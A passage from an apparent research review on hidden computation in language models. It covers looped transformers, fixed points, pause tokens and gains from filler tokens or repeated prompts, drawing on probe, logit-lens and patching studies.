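*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* does not claim to rule out hidden steps, which might be too subtle or too spread out for these methods to detect. The readings were also erratic. When the researchers applied the logit lens after the last of Huginn's four repeated layers, the top words included "friendships" and "unity". When they ran the same state through Huginn's closing layers before decoding it, the top words were digits. After the first repeated layer, the pattern was reversed. A method that can miss digits in an arithmetic problem could also miss an intermediate result. The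 paper suggests activation patching as a next step.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a different method to read activations. Their lens translates an activation into words using an estimate, averaged over many texts, of how a small change in it would change a later activation. They found an intermediate result in the larger Ouro model. For the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first pass. "Italy", which is not in the prompt, appeared in the second pass and stayed. An easier question about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands needed one pass, while the answer to 47 + 38 did not settle until the fourth. These are single examples, but Ouro's stopping gate and its outputs after each pass also suggest that most of the useful computation is done by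 the third pass. On ordinary text, the top word after three passes matched the final one for 92% of tokens.

Wang and Reid found that Huginn's answer to a prompt, such as "Tokyo" for the capital of the country famous for sushi, was readable by the second or third pass and stayed readable through all 16. They then tested whether Huginn was storing the answer or computing it again on each pass. When they stopped resupplying the input from the eighth pass on, the answer became unreadable almost immediately. When they instead replaced the input partway through with a prompt that differed by one word, Huginn switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, including those where the replacement came at the twelfth pass.

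For these simple factual questions, Huginn therefore needs only about four passes to produce an answer, and the remaining passes regenerate that answer from the input. If the answer had required a chain of 16 dependent steps, Huginn could not have restarted so late and still finished. Harder questions might use more of the passes.

### Settling into a cycle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, measured how quickly the states of four looped models settle. They ran each model on 256 GSM8K problems and compared its state at every pass with its state after 128 passes. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama with an added loop settled quickly. The smaller Ouro model kept drifting and did not reach a fixed point.

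Even after a model settles, its activations change within each pass. In a block with four layers, the state takes four different values in turn, and the next pass repeats them. Attention also settles, because each layer receives nearly the same input as in the previous pass.

Within a pass, the layers often go through the same stages as in an ordinary transformer. Information first moves between positions, a probe can read the answer best from the middle layers, and the last layers refine the prediction of the next word. Ouro's attention pattern resembles that of the ordinary Llama models, although Ouro was trained as a looped model from the start. Because Ouro has no separate closing layers, the early layers of each later pass have to undo some of the previous pass's preparation for output. Huginn is an exception, since its attention pattern doesn't match that of any ordinary model known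 to Blayney and colleagues. Its representations do improve over about the first ten passes and then level off, as one would expect from refinement.

Supplying the input again at each pass helps a model to settle. A much simplified version of the update, with one number for the state, is

$$x_{t+1} = \rho\, x_t + e,$$

where $e$ is the repeated input and $\rho$ is the share of the old state that carries over. With $e = 1$, $\rho = 0.25$ and a start at 0, the state goes 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and approaches 1.33. With $\rho = 1$ it goes 1, 2, 3 and never settles. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae in which they set $\rho$ directly, using up to 16 passes. At $\rho = 1$ the activations kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond the training range. At 0.25 the model remained stable up to 128 passes.

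The training method also matters. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with Huginn's design at a fixed five passes, then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% in models trained by backpropagating through all five passes, but by at most 2% in those trained by backpropagating through only the last two.

### What a fixed point can hide

A fixed point shows that a computation has finished, but not what kind of computation it was. Iterative refinement naturally ends in a fixed point. Once Newton's method has reached the square root of 2, for example, another step returns the same number. A finished search can also end in one. A program that tries every route through a maze and keeps the shortest will return the same route if it runs again, and a program that follows a chain of references to the end will return the same final item.

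Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, show that reaching a fixed point affects several common tests. One test skips a pass and checks whether the answer changes, on the assumption that skipping a real step of the computation should cause errors. But if the network has already reached its fixed point, skipping a pass does no harm, whatever happened in earlier passes. Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped transformers on two simple tasks. All of them were perfect at the lengths used in training, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. In the 50 networks with enough correct answers to test, skipping one pass never made a correct answer wrong, so the test could not distinguish the networks that generalised from those that failed.

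When a transformer writes a word, it attends to states from earlier words, and a looped model has a separate set of these states for each pass. Huang and colleagues report that keeping only the final set barely changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but ruins Ouro's. In Huginn, later words evidently need only the final states of earlier words. Huang and colleagues also trained a lighter network to predict the result of the passes over the prompt. When models used this prediction followed by a single real pass, they scored 1.0 to 4.5 points lower on average across benchmarks. A shorter computation can thus replace much of what the passes do when reading a prompt, though the models still used all their passes when writing the answer.

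### Passes that carry out steps

Researchers have trained small looped transformers on tasks where every intermediate result is known, to see what happens before a network settles. Each step in these tasks has only one correct outcome, so researchers can use them to test whether a network works through a chain of steps, but not whether it would compare alternatives.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave networks a cycle of 16 numbered points, listed as links in shuffled order, and asked which point lies a given number of links from a starting point. The researchers trained the networks only on the final output, except where noted. In a network that ran its four layers eight times, linear probes on eight-link questions detected the successive points in order, roughly one per pass. A network with 32 distinct layers learned the task only at a lower learning rate or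 with extra training signals at its middle layers. At the lower rate, probes on four-link questions could read almost nothing until the 25th layer, after which all the points appeared within a few layers.

The number of links the network followed in each pass depended on how many passes it had. A network with eight layers run four times still solved the eight-link questions by following several links per pass.

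Sesodia and colleagues also tested whether the network used these states. They replaced the state at the answer position with one from a run that started elsewhere on the same cycle, then let the remaining passes finish. When they did this after the second of eight passes, two of three networks always gave the answer for the other starting point. The third did so only when they replaced the state after the sixth pass. When the copied state came from a different cycle, the network should have continued from the copied point along its own cycle, but only one of five did.

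They suggest two reasons why Huginn showed so little sign of such steps. First, the earlier study did not use probes, and even in these small networks the logit lens often missed points that probes could find. Second, Huginn was trained with a varying number of passes on ordinary text, which seldom has one correct intermediate result per step. Their networks are tiny, and they did not test whether more passes would let the networks follow longer chains. On a cycle of 32 points, one of three networks followed six links, and the other two followed one or none.

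Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that track a series of shuffles and output the arrangement after each one. Instead of merging shuffles in pairs, as Merrill and Sabharwal's construction does, these networks moved along the sequence at a constant speed, which was the slowest that would let them finish within the passes allowed in training:

| Passes allowed for $n$ shuffles | Speed needed (shuffles per pass) | Measured speed |
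|---|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1 | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2 | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4 | 4.00 |

To test whether this moving front was real, they replaced the state at one position during one pass. The damage spread only to later positions, and positions the front had already passed were unaffected. The boundary between damaged and undamaged positions moved at the speed they had measured.

Extra passes helped until the front reached the end of the sequence. Networks trained with a tight limit, about eight passes for 32 shuffles, got 69% of positions right with eight passes and 97% with 16. With 48 passes, accuracy fell to 78%, another case of overthinking. On the running-parity task from the maze studies, two of four networks trained on 32 digits solved nearly every string of 128, but none solved strings of 256. Bansal and colleagues' image networks had solved strings of 512. Zhang and colleagues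 attribute the difference to attention, which lets distant positions interfere with each other, whereas an image network combines only neighbouring ones.

### Chaining facts

The networks in these experiments found all the links in the prompt, but a question such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires two facts that the model learned earlier. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) trained models on invented facts and left some of them out of every two-step question in training. An ordinary transformer never learned to combine the facts that were left out, but a model that ran the same four layers two or more times learned to do so.

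With the logit lens, the middle person (John Lennon in the example) became readable first in both kinds of model. An ordinary transformer may store the second fact only in its early layers, which it has already passed when it needs that fact. A looped transformer goes through those layers again, so it can still retrieve the fact.

With more passes at test time, a model trained with eight passes on questions of up to 16 steps could also answer questions of up to 24 steps. Beyond a certain number of passes, however, its confidence in the correct answer declined. Supplying the input again at every pass had solved this problem for mazes but did not solve it here. Stopping when the output had almost ceased to change did not work well either, because the output often stabilized while the model was still uncertain.

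Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, compared this design with one that adds the input again at every pass and runs once per input token. Both models had to start from one entity and follow a list of relations, and both had trained on lists of up to 11. They learned different procedures:

- The model that receives its input repeatedly keeps the current entity at the position where the answer will appear. At each pass, its attention moves to the next relation in the list. When the researchers inserted the entity from another question, the model applied its own next relation to it, even at steps beyond the training range.
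- The model with Kohli and colleagues' design stores each new entity at the position of the relation that produced it, so the results spread along the list. Replacing the entity at the fifth position changed the final answer to match in 73.4% of 64 questions with 14 relations.

In the second model, an entity could still be read from the state after the model had mostly lost the ability to use it. The model scored 0.650 on the next step shortly after computing the entity, but only 0.038 after further passes, although the logit lens still identified the entity correctly 96.9% of the time. Adding a particular vector to the old state raised the score to 0.698.

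### Different work in different passes

Passes that use the same weights can do different things, as Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) show in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*. Their networks also follow links around a cycle. A network's intermediate outputs advanced by one point per pass on some cycles and by two on others. Once the outputs reached the answer, they stayed there.

The researchers then froze a trained network and added a small linear layer that altered the state before one extra pass. With one version of the layer, the network advanced by one link in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without it. With another version, the network advanced by two links in 98.2% of cases. The layer handled each position separately, so it could not have followed the links by itself.

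Attention accounted for much of the effect. When the researchers copied attention patterns from a two-link run into a one-link run, the share of two-link answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%. They found the same mechanism in Ouro after brief training on stories in which people pass a letter to one another. Ouro correctly answered 251 of 256 questions about eight transfers with their added layer and none without it. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 components into the unaltered run produced 248 correct answers.

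This control weakened over repeated passes. Applying the one-link layer three times in a row gave the right point in only 56.3% of cases, and eight passes with a mixture of the two layers did so in 10.1%. The control also depended on what the network had already learned, as networks trained to advance one link per pass could rarely be made to advance two.

### Why long chains fail, and answers without steps

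Liang and colleagues traced some failures on long chains to the states that carry the computation. With lists of about 30 relations, the model that keeps its current entity at the answer position got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. When they replaced the state at that position with the one from a shorter list that began with the same relations, accuracy on the next step rose to 83.6%. The model could still carry out the step, but its state had degraded. It also had little ability to recover from an error, so the small risk of failure at each step added up. If each step had a 2% chance of failing, a chain of ten would succeed about 82% of the time and a chain of 50 only about 36%.

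A network can also answer long problems correctly without representing every step. In another of Liang and colleagues' tasks, the model repeatedly multiplies a running number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. If the next input is 10, running numbers of 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the model doesn't need to distinguish them. On this task, models extrapolated to longer inputs although many of the early running numbers were barely readable. On tasks where every distinction affects the answer, successful models of the first design represented the intermediate results much more completely. Correct answers on longer problems are therefore weak evidence of step-by-step computation unless the task rules out such shortcuts.

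## What do pause tokens gain when a model is trained with them?

Unlike looping, which adds depth, pause tokens add positions. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Think Before You Speak* and tested whether a language model can learn to use these positions.

### Delaying the answer

The pause token is one extra entry in the vocabulary. Training adjusts its vector along with the model's other weights. In the larger model, this vector accounts for about a millionth of the parameters.

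In pretraining, Goyal and colleagues insert pauses at random places in ordinary web text, about 205 in each sequence of 2,048 tokens, and trim the sequence back to its original length. The model predicts the next token as usual, but the training objective skips every position where the next token is a pause:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k \notin S} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(\tilde{p}_{k+1},\, f(\tilde{p}_{1:k})\big), \qquad S = \{k : \tilde{p}_{k+1} = \text{pause}\}.$$

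Here $\tilde{p}$ is the text with pauses, $f$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the error of one prediction. If two pauses fall between "cat" and "sat", the objective includes only the prediction of "sat" at the second pause. It leaves out the outputs at "cat" and at the first pause, where the next token is a pause, so the model never learns to write pauses itself.

The model is finetuned, which means trained further on a particular task, with 10 or 50 pauses after each question. Only the tokens of the answer count towards the error, and the model has to produce the first of them at the last pause. At test time, pauses again follow the question, and the model's outputs are ignored until the last pause, where the answer begins.

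For a 100-token question, a model with 24 layers normally computes 100 vectors in each layer, or 2,400 in total, before it begins to answer. Ten pause tokens raise that to 110 per layer and 2,640 in total, while the serial depth stays at 24. Pause tokens carry no information of their own, so they can help only if the model learns to gather or compute something useful at their positions. They could also do harm by drawing attention away from the question.

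### Pauses in pretraining, finetuning or both

Goyal and colleagues pretrained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, with and without pauses. They then finetuned each model on nine tasks, again with and without pauses. These are scores for the larger model, using whichever of 10 and 50 pauses worked better:

| Task | No pauses | Finetuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
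|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a long passage) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| Natural Questions (recall of facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| Web Questions (recall of facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |

On the other three tasks, pauses changed the score by less than two points. The gain on SQuAD is far larger than the variation between finetuning runs, which is 2.5 points without pauses and 1.0 with them. The gain on GSM8K is weak, at one point against a variation of 0.5 to 0.9. All the runs for a given method start from the same pretrained model, so these figures leave out any variation between pretraining runs. Choosing the better of two pause counts also favours pauses a little. But the researchers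 tuned the finetuning settings for the standard model, and the model pretrained with pauses saw 10% less real text.

Using pauses only in pretraining produced clear gains on just two tasks, neither of them in the table. If pretraining with pauses had helped mainly by giving the model better general representations, most of the benefit should have remained without pauses at test time. Most of it didn't, so the added positions must affect how the model answers.

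Adding pauses only in finetuning gave smaller gains on about five tasks and lowered the score on GSM8K. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that standard pretraining biases a model towards quick computations. In pretraining, the model must predict the next token immediately at every position, and brief finetuning may not be enough to teach it to leave computation for later positions. They also gave the standard model, with no pause training, 10 or 50 full stops in place of pauses and found no gain.

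The smaller model improved on six of the nine tasks, by up to 8 points on CommonsenseQA, but not on SQuAD. Goyal and colleagues suggest that it may have too few weights to carry out many different computations at the added positions, so pauses may not help a small model more than a large one, even though it has less capacity.

### Changing the number of pauses

More pauses did not always help. On GSM8K, 50 pauses brought the score back down to 7.7, close to the baseline, while on SQuAD they raised the score from 51.7 to 55.9. A model finetuned with 10 pauses still beat the baseline when it received between 5 and 25. With none, its performance dropped sharply. That is poor evidence that it needed the computation, because finetuning had also taught it to begin every answer after a pause. When Goyal and colleagues put the pauses before the question instead of after it, the SQuAD score fell to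 44.0.

Goyal and colleagues used the same number of pauses for every question in a task. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) describes a model that can output "don't know", which triggers a pause before the model tries again.

Goyal and colleagues estimate that ten pauses after a 100-token question add about as much computation as two extra layers, and they argue that two layers could not have produced the gain on SQuAD. This is plausible, but they did not train the deeper model, so their experiments only compare a model that computes more at test time with one that computes less.

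### Dots in place of written steps

It is hard to tell what a model does with its pauses on a commonsense question, because we don't know which intermediate results would help. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses a task where these results are known, a version of 3SUM. Each item in a list is a short row of digits, and three items match if every column adds up to a multiple of ten. For example, 38, 41 and 31 match because 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 and 8 + 1 + 1 = 10. The model has to determine whether the list contains a match.

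They trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters from scratch. Half of its training examples included the sums of all the pairs before the answer. The other half had dots in place of the sums, and the test used only dots. A model could solve the task by computing one pair's sum at each dot and checking in the next layer whether any third item completes it. The final position would then only need to detect whether any check succeeded.

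With six items of three digits each, models learned the task with or without dots. With 12 items, accuracy was 100% with dots and 66% without, even though the model without dots made five times as many passes through its training data. Pfau and colleagues describe the 66% as near chance. Longer items also produced a gap. With eight items, it appeared once each item had six digits.

The comparison has a flaw, because only the model with dots had also trained on written sums. Two further experiments show how much this training mattered:

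- When every training example had dots and none had written sums, accuracy on 14 items stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots.
- When the written examples instead showed a method in which later steps depended on earlier results, eight of nine runs did no better than the baseline. The ninth barely needed the dots, since it was still 93% accurate with a tenth of them.

The dots therefore helped only if training also included examples of steps that a model can do in parallel, much as London and Kanade's models learned parity only with hints.

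A second task suggests that the demonstrations alone don't account for the gain. The model had to count the pairs that add up to zero, but the digits were disguised, and only a code at the end of the input identified the disguise. The sums could not be computed before the code appeared, just as a model can't search a long document for an answer before it reaches the question. With filler after the code, the best of five runs reached 93.6% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for written steps and 78.7% for an immediate answer. The model that answered immediately did worse when written steps were added to its training.

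### What the dots contain

Pfau and colleagues then looked for evidence that the dots held partial results. They took a model trained on 14 items with 184 dots, froze everything except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 110 of them (60%). An efficient method would need roughly that many, since 14 items form 91 pairs.

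The retrained layer might have solved the problem by itself, so they repeated the test on a model trained with ten one-digit items, a task easy enough to solve without dots. That model reached perfect accuracy with 2% of the dots, so on the harder task the additional dots did contain results that the last layer needed. The test doesn't show which pair each dot handled, but it supports the explanation that the dots provide room for parallel computation. It doesn't test lookahead, because 3SUM has no later moves or states for a model to represent.

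### Added positions at equal cost

In 2025 and 2026, researchers pretrained larger models with an added position after every token and compared them with other ways of spending the computation. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PonderLM-2*, trained models on 26 billion tokens with the following results, where lower perplexity is better:

| Model | Computation per token when in use | Perplexity | Average accuracy on nine tasks |
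|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 1× | 9.04 | 47.7 |
| The same, one pause per token | 2× | 8.58 | 48.5 |
| The same, two loops | 2× | 8.35 | 49.8 |
| The same, PonderLM-2 | 2× | 7.89 | 52.3 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, twice the layers | 2× | 8.23 | 49.8 |
| 1.4 billion, three pauses per token | 4× | 8.17 | 51.0 |
| 1.4 billion, four loops | 4× | 8.04 | 50.9 |

Pauses clearly improved the model, but one pause helped less than a second loop or twice as many layers for the same computation. The model with three pauses was as accurate as the one with four loops, but its perplexity was higher.

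PonderLM-2 also adds a position after each token, but fills it with the token's final hidden state, so the second run through the layers builds on the result of the first. The method therefore adds serial depth as well as room for computation. Zeng and colleagues estimate that training takes about eight times as much compute as the ordinary model, compared with twice as much for the model with 2.8 billion parameters.

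Pauses did even less for a much smaller model. In *PonderLM*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a 70-million-parameter model. Three pauses after each token lowered its perplexity from 16.95 to 16.53, and six gave 16.55. Three loops gave 15.33. Their own method, which feeds a blend of the most likely next words back in as input, gave 14.16 with three steps. The small gain from pauses fits Goyal and colleagues' suggestion that a small model cannot make much use of added positions. In both papers, however, pauses are a baseline for a new method, so the researchers had less reason to make them work well.

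PonderLM-2's advantage disappears when models are trained with equal amounts of computation. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs this way, so those that use less computation per token could train on about twice as much text. With the largest amount of training computation, PonderLM-2 needed 0.733 bits to encode each byte of new text, compared with 0.729 for a model with two loops and 0.717 for an ordinary model with twice the layers. The paper's own design, which also passes the result at each added position on to the next token, reached 0.718 with about 46% fewer parameters than the ordinary model.

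Adding more positions in this design also stops helping beyond the range used in training. A model trained with up to two added positions per token improved from 0.789 bits with none to 0.776 with two, then worsened to 0.782 with three and 0.787 with four. Looped models often deteriorate in the same way.

*Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (Langford, Godey and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing pure pauses at equal compute. Its billion-parameter model runs a second stream of computation at every position. This stream always starts from the same learned vector, reads from the ordinary stream at each layer, and predicts the next token. Nothing else reads from it, so it takes up no space in the text. Like a pause, it adds computation without adding depth.

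After 100 billion tokens, the second stream reduced the prediction error from 2.8957 to 2.8673, so the model gave each correct token roughly 3% more probability on average. But the stream nearly doubles the computation needed for training, and an ordinary model that uses that extra computation to train on more text ends up with a slightly lower error, by 0.006.

Langford and colleagues got more improvement for the added computation by switching the stream on late. Using it for only the last quarter of training still achieved 71% of the improvement. Models with a late start also did better than the ordinary model at equal computation, by 0.005 to 0.009. Pauses can therefore be worth the extra training computation, but the margin is tiny. The result also qualifies Goyal and colleagues' finding about pretraining. A model needs a long period of training on general text to use the added computation,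 but that period can come at the end.

### Do pauses make a model prepare for later text?

An ordinary transformer uses the same vector at each position both to predict the next token and to store information that later positions will use. Langford and colleagues give prediction a separate stream so that the original vector can specialise in storage. This might encourage the pre-caching that Wu and colleagues describe, but Langford and colleagues measured only prediction error, not what the vectors contained.

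In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) finetuned a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on artificial math problems, with a pause after every step of the written solution. They then trained linear probes on the model's activations at the full stop before each pause to examine what information they contained. Without the pause, the model would have to predict the first word of the next step at this position.

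| Model | Probe accuracy, answer to the current step | Probe accuracy, answer to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 18.2% | 7.5% |
| Finetuned without pauses | 13.3% | 6.2% |
| Finetuned with pauses | 28.2% | 10.4% |

The second column is the strongest evidence of future content from any of these training experiments, but it is still weak. The probe gets the next answer wrong about nine times in ten. The current answer may also give some clue to the next one, and the probe found much more about the current answer after training with pauses. Kim and colleagues did not edit the states to see whether the next step would change. Their probes read the position before the pause, so they don't show what the model computes at the pause.

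The same experiments suggest that pauses can also reduce how much new training overwrites old training, a benefit that involves neither lookahead nor added room. Kim and colleagues trained a small transformer on one set of number sequences and then on another. It learned the second set equally well with and without pauses, but its error on the first set rose to about 6 without them and only 1.5 with them.

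They argue that this effect doesn't require pauses when the model answers. In models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, finetuning with pauses between reasoning steps raised average scores on math tests by 1.7 to 6.3 points over ordinary finetuning. More than half of the largest gain came from one set of 40 competition problems. Still, scores rose in all six models, so pauses added only in finetuning can help if placed suitably.

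Most of the tasks in these studies would not reveal lookahead even if a model were capable of it. The answer to a SQuAD question is already in the passage, for example, and recalling a fact involves no sequence of future actions. An exception is the path-finding task in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), where a model memorises the links of a star-shaped graph and then has to write out the route to a given point. The first step depends on which arm of the star contains the destination. The model learned this task faster with pauses before the answer, and faster still with more pauses.

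That could mean the model worked out later parts of the route at the pauses. It could equally have used the pauses to compare the destination with each arm in parallel, without representing the steps in between. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it measured only how quickly accuracy rose. A researcher would have to find a later point on the route in the model's states at the pauses, replace it with a point on another arm, and check whether the model's first step changed to match.

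## Why do recent models gain from filler text they were not trained to use?

Goyal and colleagues found no gain when they gave an ordinary language model full stops in place of trained pauses. Their model had only a billion parameters, but an early test on a model with 175 billion gave the same result. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether chain of thought helps because of its content or only because it gives the model more computation before the answer. They had the larger model write out its reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, then replaced the reasoning with strings of dots of various lengths. Accuracy did not rise at any length, and on some sets it fell slightly.

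Dots had little chance to raise accuracy on most of these questions, because even written reasoning changed it by less than five points on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, but dots did not help there either.

### Gains in newer models

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested filler on newer models and got a different result. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and then a math problem, followed by either filler, usually the numbers from 1 up to some limit, or more copies of the problem. The model then had to answer immediately, with only a number.

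One test set had 907 mostly easy competition problems for school students, such as how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. The other consisted of generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. These are the percentages of competition problems that some of the models solved:

| Model | Problem only | Counting to 300 | Five copies of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
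| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 20.9 | – | 26.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

Opus 4.5's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 47% to 59% with counting to 100 as filler, and to 60% with ten copies of the problem. Six models showed no reliable gain on either set: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

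More capable models tend to gain more from filler text, but a model's skill at answering immediately doesn't fully explain whether it gains. Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5.1 solved the same share of problems without filler, yet extra copies of the problem helped only Sonnet 3.5. Some other difference in design or training must matter, but these results can't identify it.

Very long filler often does harm. Opus 4's score on the competition problems rose from 37.0% to 44.0% with filler that counted to 300, then fell to 40.6% when the count went to 3,000. Gemini 3 Pro gained seven points from filler on the competition problems, but its arithmetic accuracy dropped from 53.2% to 31.8% with counting to 100. Ten copies of the problem raised its arithmetic score to 68.3%, so the model could use some kinds of extra text but not others.

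A reader suggested that filler might help only by signaling that a correct answer matters. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 that filler would follow and then leaving it out. The model solved 45.8% of the problems, almost the same as with the ordinary prompt. With counting as filler, it solved 50.4% when the filler wasn't mentioned in the prompt and 51.1% when the numbers were described there as distractors. This model's gain therefore depends on the filler itself and hardly at all on how the prompt describes it. Dots and lorem ipsum worked about as well as counting.

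The gain from filler is small compared with the gain from written reasoning, which let Opus 4.5 solve 90.6% of the competition problems. Greenblatt could not rule out that filler helps only with the arithmetic in those problems.

Greenblatt described the effect as a very basic form of "meta-cognition", meaning that the model controls somewhat flexibly what it computes at each added position. When readers questioned this, Greenblatt agreed that the cause might be something less interesting. Accuracy scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because a fixed procedure that uses whatever positions are available would also produce a gain.

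In a follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt tested questions that chain facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death. To answer this two-step question, the model has to recall that Euler died at 76 and then that element 76 is osmium. Filler text counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% on two-step questions but only from 5% to 7% on three-step questions.

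These lookups are serial, and filler adds no serial depth. But a model with enough layers for both lookups could still gain, for example by attempting the first one at several positions, which would make its result more likely to be available to a later layer.

### Why repeating the problem is different

A second copy of a problem adds positions, as filler does, but it also lets the model process the problem again with the whole problem already in context. For example, if a list of 50 names comes before the question "What's the 25th name?", the model processes the first copy of the list before it reaches the question, but it can use the question when it processes the second copy.

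In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models the prompt twice and asked them not to reason. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on the list of names rose from 21% to 97%. For multiple-choice questions, the gains were larger when the options came before the question, which would be expected if repetition helps by letting the model reread the options after seeing the question.

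Leviathan and colleagues also padded the prompt with full stops to the same length, which did not improve performance. They used different tasks from Greenblatt's and told the models to ignore the full stops, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, the padding test shows that repetition can help where added positions alone don't. This may be why Qwen3-235B gained about four points from copies of the competition problems and only one from counting.

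Repetition doesn't always help. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, 2024) repeated only the question, up to five times, for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. With the same wording each time, accuracy changed by at most two points on three sets of factual questions.

### Four tasks with known steps

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, like Pfau and colleagues, used questions whose intermediate results are known. They tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose weights are public, so they could examine the activations as well as the answers. The table gives accuracy without filler and with the best filler they report:

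| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts added | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a recalled name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | Several variables defined from each other | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

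The equations were somewhat easier for Kimi K2, so the two models' scores on that task are not comparable. On the two-fact task, filler consisting of counting corrected DeepSeek V3's answers to about 9% of questions. The model's net gain was small, so the filler must also have made a fair number of right answers wrong.

Dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains. Scrambled sequences of numbers or letters did about ten points worse on the one-fact task. As in Greenblatt's tests, the gains levelled off with more filler and then shrank.

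Filler placed before the question gave no gain on these tasks. Tokens before the question can't attend to it, so the model can't use those positions to compute anything about it. If filler worked only by putting the model into a more careful mode, or by making the prompt longer, it should also have helped when placed before the question.

The effect depends heavily on the model and the task. A 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition. DeepSeek V3 improved only from 16.7% to 18.0% on Greenblatt's arithmetic, although filler nearly doubled its accuracy on the equations. One difference is that the equations include variables irrelevant to the question, so the model has to find the relevant definitions. It might do that more reliably with more positions at which to search.

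Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, also gained from filler when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on adding two facts and from 31% to 46% on the equations. Filler also helped when the model wrote it itself. Its accuracy on the equations was 29% when it answered immediately, 39% when it first wrote 25 dots, and 46% when it first wrote 25 counting numbers. These figures leave out the roughly three in ten attempts in which it didn't follow the format.

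### One addition, as decoded

When the prompt includes filler dots, information about the question reaches the answer partly through them. Brauer and colleagues measured how DeepSeek V3 divides its attention at the position where it writes the answer. Without filler, the share going to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, only 3–4% goes to the question at that layer, while 13% goes to the filler if there are ten dots and 18% if there are a hundred. The dots attend to the question and to earlier dots. With or without filler, most of the attention goes to the instructions and solved examples.

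To find out what the dots contain, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to every dot in the second half of the layers. They subtracted each word's average score across all questions, to remove words that always rank high, and added up the remaining scores. For one question about two elements, the highest-ranking words included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "93", "5" and "Np". Boron has atomic number 5, and neptunium (Np) has 93. The list also included "Californ", the beginning of californium, whose atomic number is 98, the sum of the two. That could be a coincidence, since uranium also appeared and has no role in the calculation.

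The numbers also appear in a consistent arrangement. With ten dots, on questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the logit lens finds each one best at these places:

| Value | Best position | Layer | Questions where it is the top number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | The label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 79% |
| Second atomic number | One of the dots | 51 | 58% |
| Sum | The position where the answer begins | 59 | 89% |

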